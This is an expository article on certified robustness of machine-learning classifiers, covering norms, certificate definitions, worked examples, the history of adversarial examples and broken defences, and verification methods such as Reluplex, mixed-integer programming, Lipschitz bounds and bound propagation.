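# Certified robustness: from classifiers to sequential decisions

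## What a robustness certificate promises about one input

Certified robustness is a mathematically proven guarantee that a machine-learning model's output will stay the same however someone changes a given input within a stated limit. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a road sign. They later extended it to reinforcement learning, where a program makes many decisions in a row.

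The demand for proof of robustness grew out of a weakness that two research groups described independently in 2013. Trained image classifiers often switch to a wrong answer when someone makes a carefully chosen change to the picture, even one too faint for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that these perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail when someone searches for the worst case.

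### How large a small change is

A guarantee about small changes needs a measure of size. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and researchers usually rescale them from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. A perturbation is a second list of the same length, added to the first. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. All points within a distance r of an input form a ball around it. The ball is round in the ℓ2 norm and a cube in the ℓ∞ norm, where every entry can change by up to r at once.

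An ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated that a change of ℓ2 size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The same budget spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph would change each value by about two thirds of a level.

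The usual ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, are 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no stated reason for these choices, so they measured the distances between images of different classes. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair from different classes differed by 0.27 in ℓ∞, about 69 levels. Among German traffic signs, the closest such pair differed by only 0.07. A budget of 0.3, common for handwritten digits, would make no sense for the traffic signs, because two signs with different meanings would lie inside each other's balls.

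A guarantee for one kind of ball also gives a guarantee for the other, sometimes with a much smaller radius. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion. An ℓ∞ guarantee of radius r also covers ℓ2 changes up to r, but an ℓ2 guarantee of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of entries. For the 224-pixel photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only about a third of one brightness level, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

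### The definition, and a case to work by hand

Let f be a classifier, x an input and B(x) the perturbation set, meaning all the changed inputs that the guarantee is to cover. The classifier is certifiably robust at x when one can prove that

for every x′ in B(x), f(x′) = f(x).

The proof is a certificate. When B(x) is a ball, its radius is the certified radius. The proof must cover every point in B(x), and a ball contains far more points than anyone could test one at a time. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) stresses that such a guarantee holds whatever caused the change, whether an attack of any kind, noise or a failing sensor.

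Brau and colleagues stress that being robust is different from being provably robust. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, and a classifier simple enough to analyze easily may still change its answer when its input changes very slightly.

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives certificates from this margin. If the margin stays above zero throughout the perturbation set, the prediction cannot change there, so certifying an input means showing that the lowest margin in the set is positive.

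For a linear classifier, one can compute the certificate by hand. Take two classes and a score, w·x + b, where a positive score means the first class and a negative score the second. Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so an attacker has to lower it by 20 to reach the boundary between the classes.

- **ℓ2 ball.** The fastest way down is straight against w. Each unit of distance lowers the score by the Euclidean length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The radius is 20/5 = 4, and the attacker reaches the boundary at (0.6, 0.8), where 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.
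- **ℓ∞ ball.** Both coordinates can fall together, so each unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. The radius is 20/7 ≈ 2.86, and the attacker reaches the boundary near (0.14, 1.14).

Any change smaller than these radii leaves the class unchanged. Both calculations use the same classifier and input, so the radii differ only because the perturbation sets differ. Risse and colleagues prove the general rule that the radius equals the size of the score divided by the norm of w that is "dual" to the norm measuring the perturbation. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of w for ℓ2 and the sum of its absolute entries for ℓ∞. The two radii are close in two dimensions, but with the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and weights of equal size, the ℓ∞ radius would be about 55 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius.

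### Sound, complete, and merely unbroken

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls a radius sound if the prediction is constant within it, and complete if any larger radius would include a point with a different prediction. In the example above, an ℓ2 radius of 4 is both sound and complete. A radius of 3 would be sound but incomplete, and a radius of 5 would be unsound.

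For neural networks, completeness takes a lot of computation, and most practical methods give it up. They provide only a one-way implication, which is how *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate. If the method certifies the input, the prediction is constant on the set. If it does not, the prediction may change somewhere on the set, or it may be constant and the method too weak to prove it.

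A certificate with a sound proof can also be wrong when a computer calculates it, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. Jin and colleagues tested random linear classifiers, for which the radius formula is exact, by searching for inputs just inside the computed radius that changed the predicted class. They succeeded more than half the time when they measured distance with ordinary floating-point software. They succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when they used a rigorous bound on the distance. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on each number so that rounding cannot enlarge the certified radius.

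The usual alternative to a proof is to attack the classifier and count the successes, but one attack's failure does not show that others would fail too. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, report both kinds of evidence for one network that classifies handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. Its error was 1.80% on unaltered digits and 4.11% under the strongest attack they tried. They proved that no attack of that size could raise the error above 5.82%. The true worst-case error is between 4.11% and 5.82%, and for the 1.71% of digits in that gap they had neither a successful attack nor a certificate.

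In the same tests, a network trained in the ordinary way had an error of 1.07% on clean digits and 81.68% under attack. The proof method certified none of the digits, not even the 18% that the network still classified correctly under attack. Certificates of this kind are most useful for networks trained with certification in mind.

### Constant is not the same as correct

The definition does not refer to the true class of x. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate can prove that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the right answer at the moment of use, which no current method comes close to providing. For this reason, Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of the certified radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The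 radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, and if the original prediction is wrong, that change may be a correction.

Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer. It earns a certificate at every point and every radius, and it is useless. (Milder forms of excessive constancy do harm too, when a classifier disregards a change that ought to matter.)

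Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. On a test with ten equally common classes, the constant classifier scores only 10% at every radius.

Zargarbashi and colleagues give figures that show how much the second condition matters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, a mid-sized network had certificates for 64.9% of its predictions, but only 53.6% were both certified and correct, so about one certified prediction in six was wrong. A larger system had certificates for 79.0% and a certified accuracy of 55.2%. Most of the 14.1-point increase in certificates came from stable wrong answers, so the share of certificates alone overstates the larger system's advantage.

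For the mid-sized network, the share of wrong answers falls to about one in eight at a radius of 0.5. This agrees with Wong and Kolter's observation that misclassified digits tended to lie closer to a class boundary than the rest. Cullen and colleagues warn that treating a large radius as a sign of a correct answer is a rule of thumb with no theoretical support.

Certified accuracy also depends on the radius chosen, and so does the ranking of methods. Risse and colleagues found the same problem with error rates under attack. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples erred on 38% of images and one trained with Wong and Kolter's method on 43%. At 8/255, the first network erred on 92% and the second on 73%. They recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of error against budget.

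### One input at a time

A robustness certificate applies to a single input. No classifier that takes real-valued inputs and ever changes its prediction can be robust everywhere, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows with a short argument. If two inputs have different predictions, the prediction must change at some point on the straight line between them, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with different predictions.

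The smallest example is a classifier with a single feature that switches class at about 0.6946. The input 0.7 has a certificate of radius 0.0054, which is its approximate distance from that threshold, while the input 0.6946 can have no certificate because it lies roughly at the threshold.

They also call certification futile and say that any classifier declared robust is guaranteed not to be, which seems too strong. The proof for 0.7 holds whatever happens at 0.6946, and a certificate for one input was never meant to establish more. Their argument is a valid objection to using "certified" to describe the classifier as a whole. A certified accuracy of 54% is measured on one set of test images. It gives statistical grounds to expect a similar result on new images from the same source, but a new image has no certificate until someone computes one for it.

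An experimenter has the clean input and asks what an attacker could do to it, but a deployed classifier may receive an input that an attacker has already changed, with no access to the original. The certificate still helps if the attacker could move the input by at most r. If the received input has a certificate of radius r, the original lies in the certified ball around it, because distance is the same in both directions. The classifier would therefore have given the original the same class, so any change the attacker made did not affect the prediction.

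Wong and Kolter conclude that if a received input has a certificate, no earlier alteration can have changed the classifier's answer from right to wrong. A person can review the inputs that have no certificate, though some of these will be unaltered.

Some kinds of change are not symmetric. If the attacker can insert words into a text, the ball around the received text must consist of texts made by deleting words from it, since only deletions lead back to the original. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set the inverse ball.

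The certificate's weak point is that it covers only changes within the radius r. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered an ImageNet photograph by more than its certified radius while keeping it natural to the eye. The altered photograph received a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. This did not make the original's certificate false, because the change was larger than the radius it covered.

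Some certificates hold only with high probability. The radius of 4 in the linear example is certain, apart from rounding error. Cohen and colleagues instead estimate the radius from random samples, and an unlucky draw can make the estimate too large. Each of their certificates holds with probability at least 1 − α, and they set α to 0.001 in most experiments. The uncertainty comes only from the sampling. Unless the draw was unlucky, the certificate covers every point in the ball, however skilled the attacker. At that α, someone who certifies 10,000 inputs can expect at most ten false certificates on average, but cannot tell which ones they are.

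Zargarbashi and colleagues loosen the guarantee further to save computing time. They limit only the average share of future inputs that are approved even though an attacker has flipped the prediction. The limit is 5% in their main experiments, but the share can be higher for a rare class.

### Terms for decisions in sequence

In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that receives an observation at each step and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. After each action it receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the total reward is the sum of the rewards in that episode. In a standard exercise, the agent balances a pole on a cart. It observes four numbers, which give the position and speed of the cart and the pole, and pushes the cart left or right.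 It earns one point for each step the pole stays upright. A policy that chooses among a few actions is a classifier of observations, except that each choice affects what the agent observes next.

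## 2013 to 2018: why defences kept failing, and the first certificates

One of the two 2013 discoveries came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers have an obvious reason to alter their inputs. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers that label a file malicious when a score is above zero. Their attack uses the gradient of the score, a list of how fast the score changes as each entry of the input changes. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats, staying within a fixed distance of the original file.

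They tried this on detectors that flag malicious PDF files by counting how often each keyword occurs. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions got past a linear detector almost every time. Attackers who could not see inside the detector did nearly as well by training a copy of it on only 100 files.

Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade because their score is almost flat far from the class boundary, so the gradient there is close to zero and the attack stalls after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulled the file towards known harmless files, many more of the attacks succeeded. The earlier failures had come from a search that missed changes that would have worked, a possibility that later designers of defences often overlooked.

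Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, a well-known classifier of ImageNet photographs, the typical change per value was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two brightness levels out of 255. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%.

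Networks trained on different data also shared some of these weak spots. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection and altered test images to fool one of them. When the changes were enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, the other network misclassified 43% of the altered images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

### Training on attacks

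Both groups suggested adversarial training, which adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on digits and reduced a small network's ordinary test error to below 1.2%, from 1.6% with standard training, but their search for altered inputs was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the method practical with a much faster attack. They attributed the vulnerability to neural networks being nearly linear. In a linear model, thousands of tiny changes to the input add up if each moves the score in the intended direction, so an attacker can change the score substantially with one gradient calculation and one step.

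The best-known version, by Madry and colleagues in 2018, states the aim as a min-max problem. Let the loss be a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimize

the average over training inputs x of [ the maximum over perturbations δ in the ball of loss(x + δ; θ) ].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network at every training step, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and moves the point back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

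This approximation is why adversarial training gives no guarantee. An attacker could use any perturbation the search finds, so the highest loss found is at most the true maximum. If the search finds a perturbation with a loss of 0.4 but misses one with a loss of 3, training minimizes only the 0.4 loss. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes adversarial training as minimizing a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas training for certificates minimizes an upper bound, which is needed to rule out an attack.

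### Defences that fell to better attacks

By 2017 several groups had turned from classifying altered images correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

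One of the ten, by Grosse and colleagues, gave a digit classifier an eleventh class for adversarial examples and trained it on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of new attacks aimed at the original, undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the network with the extra class, and it succeeded every time. The average Euclidean size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. They also found that the obvious choice of loss for the attacker to minimize often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

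Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness, without proof, against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, which deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the defenders had chosen.

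Defences can make gradients useless in several ways, and the attacker has a remedy for each. Some defences clean up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the real defence forwards and compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Other defences alter the image at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long loop of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can avoid this by rewriting the problem in other variables.

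These attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences, used alone, to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh, for handwritten digits, to 55%. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. The one by Madry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8 levels, though its true worst-case accuracy could be lower.

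Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Two of them are that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, and that a larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker. Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the list does not cover every case, so passing it does not prove that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit.

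### Exact proofs by splitting cases

Most image classifiers of the period consisted of layers that compute weighted sums and then apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each sum z. A ReLU unit is on when z is positive and outputs z unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Fixing which units are on reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which is easy to check.

A toy network shows how this gives a proof. Its input is a single number x, and we want a certificate for every x between −1 and 1. The network has two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its margin is 1.5 minus the sum of their outputs.

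- With only the first unit on, x lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5.
- With only the second unit on, x lies between −1 and 0 and the margin is 1.5 + x, again at least 0.5.
- With both units off, x is 0 and the margin is 1.5. They cannot both be on.

The lowest margin on the interval is 0.5, so the prediction is constant there. Each case is a linear program, the problem of minimizing a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves these quickly. Linear inequalities can describe an ℓ∞ ball because its sides are flat.

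Verifying properties of a ReLU network is hard because a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network could also be used to solve a large family of famously hard problems quickly.

Their program, Reluplex, is often much faster than this worst case because it delays splitting. It gives each unit separate input and output variables, and at first allows the output to differ from what the unit would compute from the input. It searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and corrects these mismatches as it goes. It splits the problem into cases where a unit is "on" or "off" only after correcting that unit five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units,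 which may fix them as on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

They applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU units and took five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. In one series of tests, they checked whether a network's advice was constant on ℓ∞ balls around five chosen inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved that the advice was constant at a radius of 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the largest radius with constant advice lies between the two.

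Reluplex computes with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the algorithm to convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

Tjeng and colleagues handed the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y then satisfies

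y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

The conditions force y = 0 when a = 0 (the unit is off) and y = z when a = 1 (the unit is on). A unit whose input cannot change sign anywhere in the perturbation set needs no switch a, so Tjeng and colleagues tightened the bounds l and u before starting the main search. Their program found the smallest adversarial perturbation 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

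This was fast enough to close the gap that Wong and Kolter had left for handwritten digits between the error their attack found and the upper bound they proved. The exact worst-case error is 4.38%. Tjeng and colleagues also computed the exact worst-case error of three more networks of the same design that had been trained for larger perturbations.

| ℓ∞ budget | Error under a strong gradient attack | True worst-case error | Earlier proved upper bound |
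|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At a budget of 0.4, the attack missed almost ten vulnerable digits in every hundred, even though nobody had designed these networks to hide their gradients. The earlier proofs overestimated the number of vulnerable digits by even more.

The largest network in their tests had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver left 0.31% of the images undecided. But this network, trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, misclassified 73% of unaltered images, so the result is weak evidence that the solver could verify a network accurate enough to be useful.

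The number of units is also a poor guide to how long verification takes. A digit classifier with 500 units took 312 seconds per image on average, about twenty times as long as the network with 107,496 units. The number of units that could be either on or off within the perturbation set matters more. Of two digit classifiers with 4,804 units each, the one trained with Wong and Kolter's method had about 121 such units per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the adversarially trained one had about 546 and took 136 seconds. A larger perturbation set generally also increases the number of these units, which helps explain why the aircraft proofs slowed so sharply as the radius grew.

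### Limits on how fast a score can change

Bounding how fast the network's scores can change avoids splitting altogether. Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated such bounds in 2013. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For Euclidean distances, a ReLU layer's constant is at most the norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, because applying ReLU afterwards never moves two points further apart. If the first layer stretches a perturbation by at most L₁ and the second stretches the result by at most L₂, together they stretch it by at most L₁ × L₂. This product rule extends to any number of layers, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the short proof.

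Szegedy and colleagues found bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers of AlexNet, with a product of about 790,000. They pointed out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small one would guarantee that there are none nearby. They suggested penalizing large layer bounds during training but did not calculate a certified radius.

Hein and Andriushchenko did so in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, with a bound specific to each input. Let f_j(x) be the score of class j, let c be the predicted class, and let ∇ denote the gradient. For any R > 0, let G_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖ over all points y within distance R of x, measured in the dual norm. Their theorem states that the prediction cannot change within the radius

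r = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / G_j(R) }.

The proof uses the straight line from x to the perturbed input, along which the lead of class c over class j shrinks by at most G_j(R) per unit of distance. To eliminate this lead, a perturbation must be at least as large as the lead at x divided by G_j(R). The bound G_j(R) holds only within distance R of x, so the certificate cannot exceed R. A larger R raises this cap but may increase G_j(R) by bringing steeper regions into the ball, so the theorem uses the R that gives the largest certificate.

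Suppose there are two classes, the lead is 1.5, and it can shrink at a rate of at most 1 within distance 2 of the input but at a rate of 10 further away. Taking R = 2 gives a radius of 1.5, whereas using the steepest rate anywhere would give only 0.15. Such a difference in rates is plausible, because a good classifier should be nearly flat within each class and steep only at the boundaries.

The theorem requires scores with continuous gradients. This excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, so Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation. Applying the theorem also requires an upper bound on G_j(R) over the whole ball. They derived this bound for networks with a single hidden layer and for kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. For deeper networks the calculation grows rapidly, because it has to treat almost every path through the network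 separately. For linear classifiers the radius is exact and equals the one worked out by hand earlier.

In experiments on networks with 1,024 hidden units, they compared these local certificates with ones based on a single global constant. The global certificates averaged between 13% and 69% of the size of the local ones, depending on the images and the training method. They also trained networks with a penalty on differences between the class gradients at the training points. On handwritten digits, this enlarged the certificates with little or no loss of accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it brought no clear improvement. For one image of a 1, the smallest change they found that made the penalized network classify it as an 8 was more than twice as large as the changes that fooled two conventionally trained networks, and the altered digit looked halfway to an 8.

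Hein and Andriushchenko presented their guarantees for individual inputs as the first of their kind, although Katz and colleagues had proved radii for individual inputs earlier the same year. Their new contribution was a formula that needs no search over on-off patterns. For a 32-layer network, Hein and Andriushchenko could report only the results of attacks, and they called good certificates for deep networks a major open problem.

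### The margin rule

With a global Lipschitz constant, the certificate becomes simple enough for a network of any depth. Let F(x) be the list of all class scores and let L be its Lipschitz constant, measuring both inputs and lists of scores by Euclidean length. A perturbation δ then moves the list by at most L‖δ‖. To overtake the predicted class, a rival has to close the margin. The attacker does this most efficiently by lowering the top score by some amount t and raising the rival's by t. That closes the margin by 2t and moves the list by √(t² + t²) = √2·t, so each unit of movement closes the margin by at most √2. The margin can therefore fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the prediction is constant within the radius

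r = margin / (√2 · L).

For a network with three layers of norm 2, the product rule gives L = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An input with margin 3 then has a radius of 3 / (1.414 × 8), or about 0.27. If L were 790,000, the figure for AlexNet, even a margin of 10 would give a radius below 0.00001.

The radius is this small mostly because the product of the norms is a loose bound. Multiplying the norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which need not be true. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every point to where it started, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would give a bound of about a million, and the true constant would still be 1. The product also doesn't account for ReLU units that are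 off near the given input and so pass on no change.

Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of L has limited benefit because ordinary training does not move class boundaries away from the inputs. Shrinking the weights alone does not help. In a ReLU network without constant terms, halving the weights in all three layers reduces L from 8 to 1 but also divides every score by 8. The margin falls from 3 to 0.375, so the radius is still 0.27. Training has to produce margins that are large relative to L.

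Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, limit L by keeping the weight matrices close to orthogonal during training. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its norm is 1 and the product of the norms stays at 1 however many layers there are. Because no direction is stretched more than another, this also removes the misalignment that made the product loose. With orthogonal layers and the same margin of 3, the three-layer network would have a radius of 2.12.

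Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, also used the margin during training. By the rule above, certifying a radius of 0.5 with L = 8 requires a margin of about 5.7, so a network can be trained to reach the margin required at the current value of L. Their procedure significantly enlarged the certified regions and produced useful certificates even for large networks. Once L is known, computing a certificate requires only the scores the network already computes for its prediction.

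## 2017 to 2018: bounding every output a network can reach

The margin rule reduces a whole network to one number, its Lipschitz constant, so it often proves very little. Exact solvers find the true answer but may have to search an enormous number of on-off patterns. In 2017 and 2018, several groups developed methods between these extremes. The inputs in a perturbation set produce a set of output scores whose shape is usually too complicated to describe. The new methods enclose this set in a larger one with a simple shape, such as a box, and check whether the predicted class has the highest score at every point in the larger set.

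These methods enclose the outputs a network can reach in a larger, simpler set, which researchers call a relaxation, and check whether the same class wins everywhere in that set. If it does, the input has a certificate, because the set contains every output the network can reach. If it does not, the input may still be robust, because the point where another class wins may be one that no allowed input produces. The methods are therefore sound but not complete. A relaxation is tighter the less it adds to the true set.

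A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to compare the methods. Its two class scores are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At the input (1, 1) the scores are 0 and 1, so the network predicts the second class with a margin h₂ − h₁ of 1. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to ε, where ε is below 0.5. The second unit then always stays on. If the first unit is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1. If it is on, the margin is (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 1. In both cases the lowest value in the ℓ∞ ball is 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.3 the true minimum is 0.4, which is positive, so a good method should certify the input.

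### Boxes

The cheapest relaxation is a box, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the calculation layer by layer. Suppose the values entering a linear layer have centre μ and radius r, both lists of numbers. If the layer has weights W and constants b, the values leaving it have

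centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The absolute values appear because, in the worst case, each entry moves in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so one simply applies it to the lower and upper limits.

In the example the calculation runs as follows.

- Both inputs have centre 1 and radius ε.
- After the linear layer, x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and radius 2ε, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 has centre 1 and radius 2ε.
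- After ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 2ε, and h₂ lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε.
- The margin is at least (1 − 2ε) − 2ε = 1 − 4ε.

At ε = 0.3 this gives −0.2, so interval bound propagation fails to certify an input that is robust. The score h₁ reaches 2ε only if x₁ rises and x₂ falls, while h₂ reaches its minimum only if both fall. No input meets both conditions, but a box cannot represent the fact that both scores depend on x₁.

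The overestimate grows with depth. If one layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b) and the next does the same, together they produce (2a, 2b), so a radius of ε should become 2ε. The interval calculation doubles the radius at each layer, giving 4ε. Each further pair of such layers doubles the ratio of the calculated radius to the true one.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the bounds slightly by merging the network's last linear layer with the subtraction of one class score from another. This cancels anything the two scores share before the bounds are computed. The whole method takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network.

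### A triangle around each ReLU

A tighter relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Let y now stand for a ReLU unit's input and z for its output, and suppose that y lies between l and u. If l is positive or u is negative, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation. If l is below 0 and u above it, the linear relaxation replaces z = max(0, y) with three inequalities:

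z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The graph of ReLU is a bent line through (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The inequalities describe the triangle with those three corners. Allowing the on-off switch in the exact solver's conditions to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle and turns the mixed-integer program into an ordinary linear one.

In the example, the first unit has l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the sloping line gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. The second unit is always on, so h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1. The margin is then at least

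(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − ε = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1 − ε,

which is lowest when both inputs fall by ε and equals 1 − 3ε there. At ε = 0.3 the proved margin is 0.1, so the linear relaxation certifies the input that intervals could not. It still falls short of the true 0.4. At the corner where both inputs fall by ε, the first unit's input is 0 and so is its real output, but the triangle allows an output of up to ε.

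### A bound from one backward pass

Solving a linear program for every image and every rival class is slow, and training would need the solutions at every step. Wong and Kolter avoided this by using duality. Every linear program that minimizes one quantity has a dual that maximizes another. Any admissible setting of the dual's variables gives a number no higher than the original minimum, so even a poor setting gives a valid bound, though a weak one.

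They found an admissible setting that can be computed in one backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. In the example, this pass has four steps.

- Start with the weights of the margin, which are +1 on h₂ and −1 on h₁.
- Go back through ReLU. A unit that is always on keeps its weight, a unit that is always off gets 0, and an undecided unit has its weight multiplied by u/(u − l), here 1/2. The weights become +1 and −1/2.
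- Go back through the linear layer. The weight on x₁ is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the weight on x₂ is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2.
- Evaluate the result at x, which gives 1/2 + 3/2 − 1 = 1. Subtract ε times the sum of the absolute input weights, or 2ε. Then subtract a further ε for the undecided unit, its weight of 1/2 times the 2ε by which its input can fall below zero.

The total is 1 − 3ε, which equals the linear program's minimum. In larger networks, the pass can give a total below that minimum. It also requires l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter compute these by running the same kind of pass for each unit, layer by layer.

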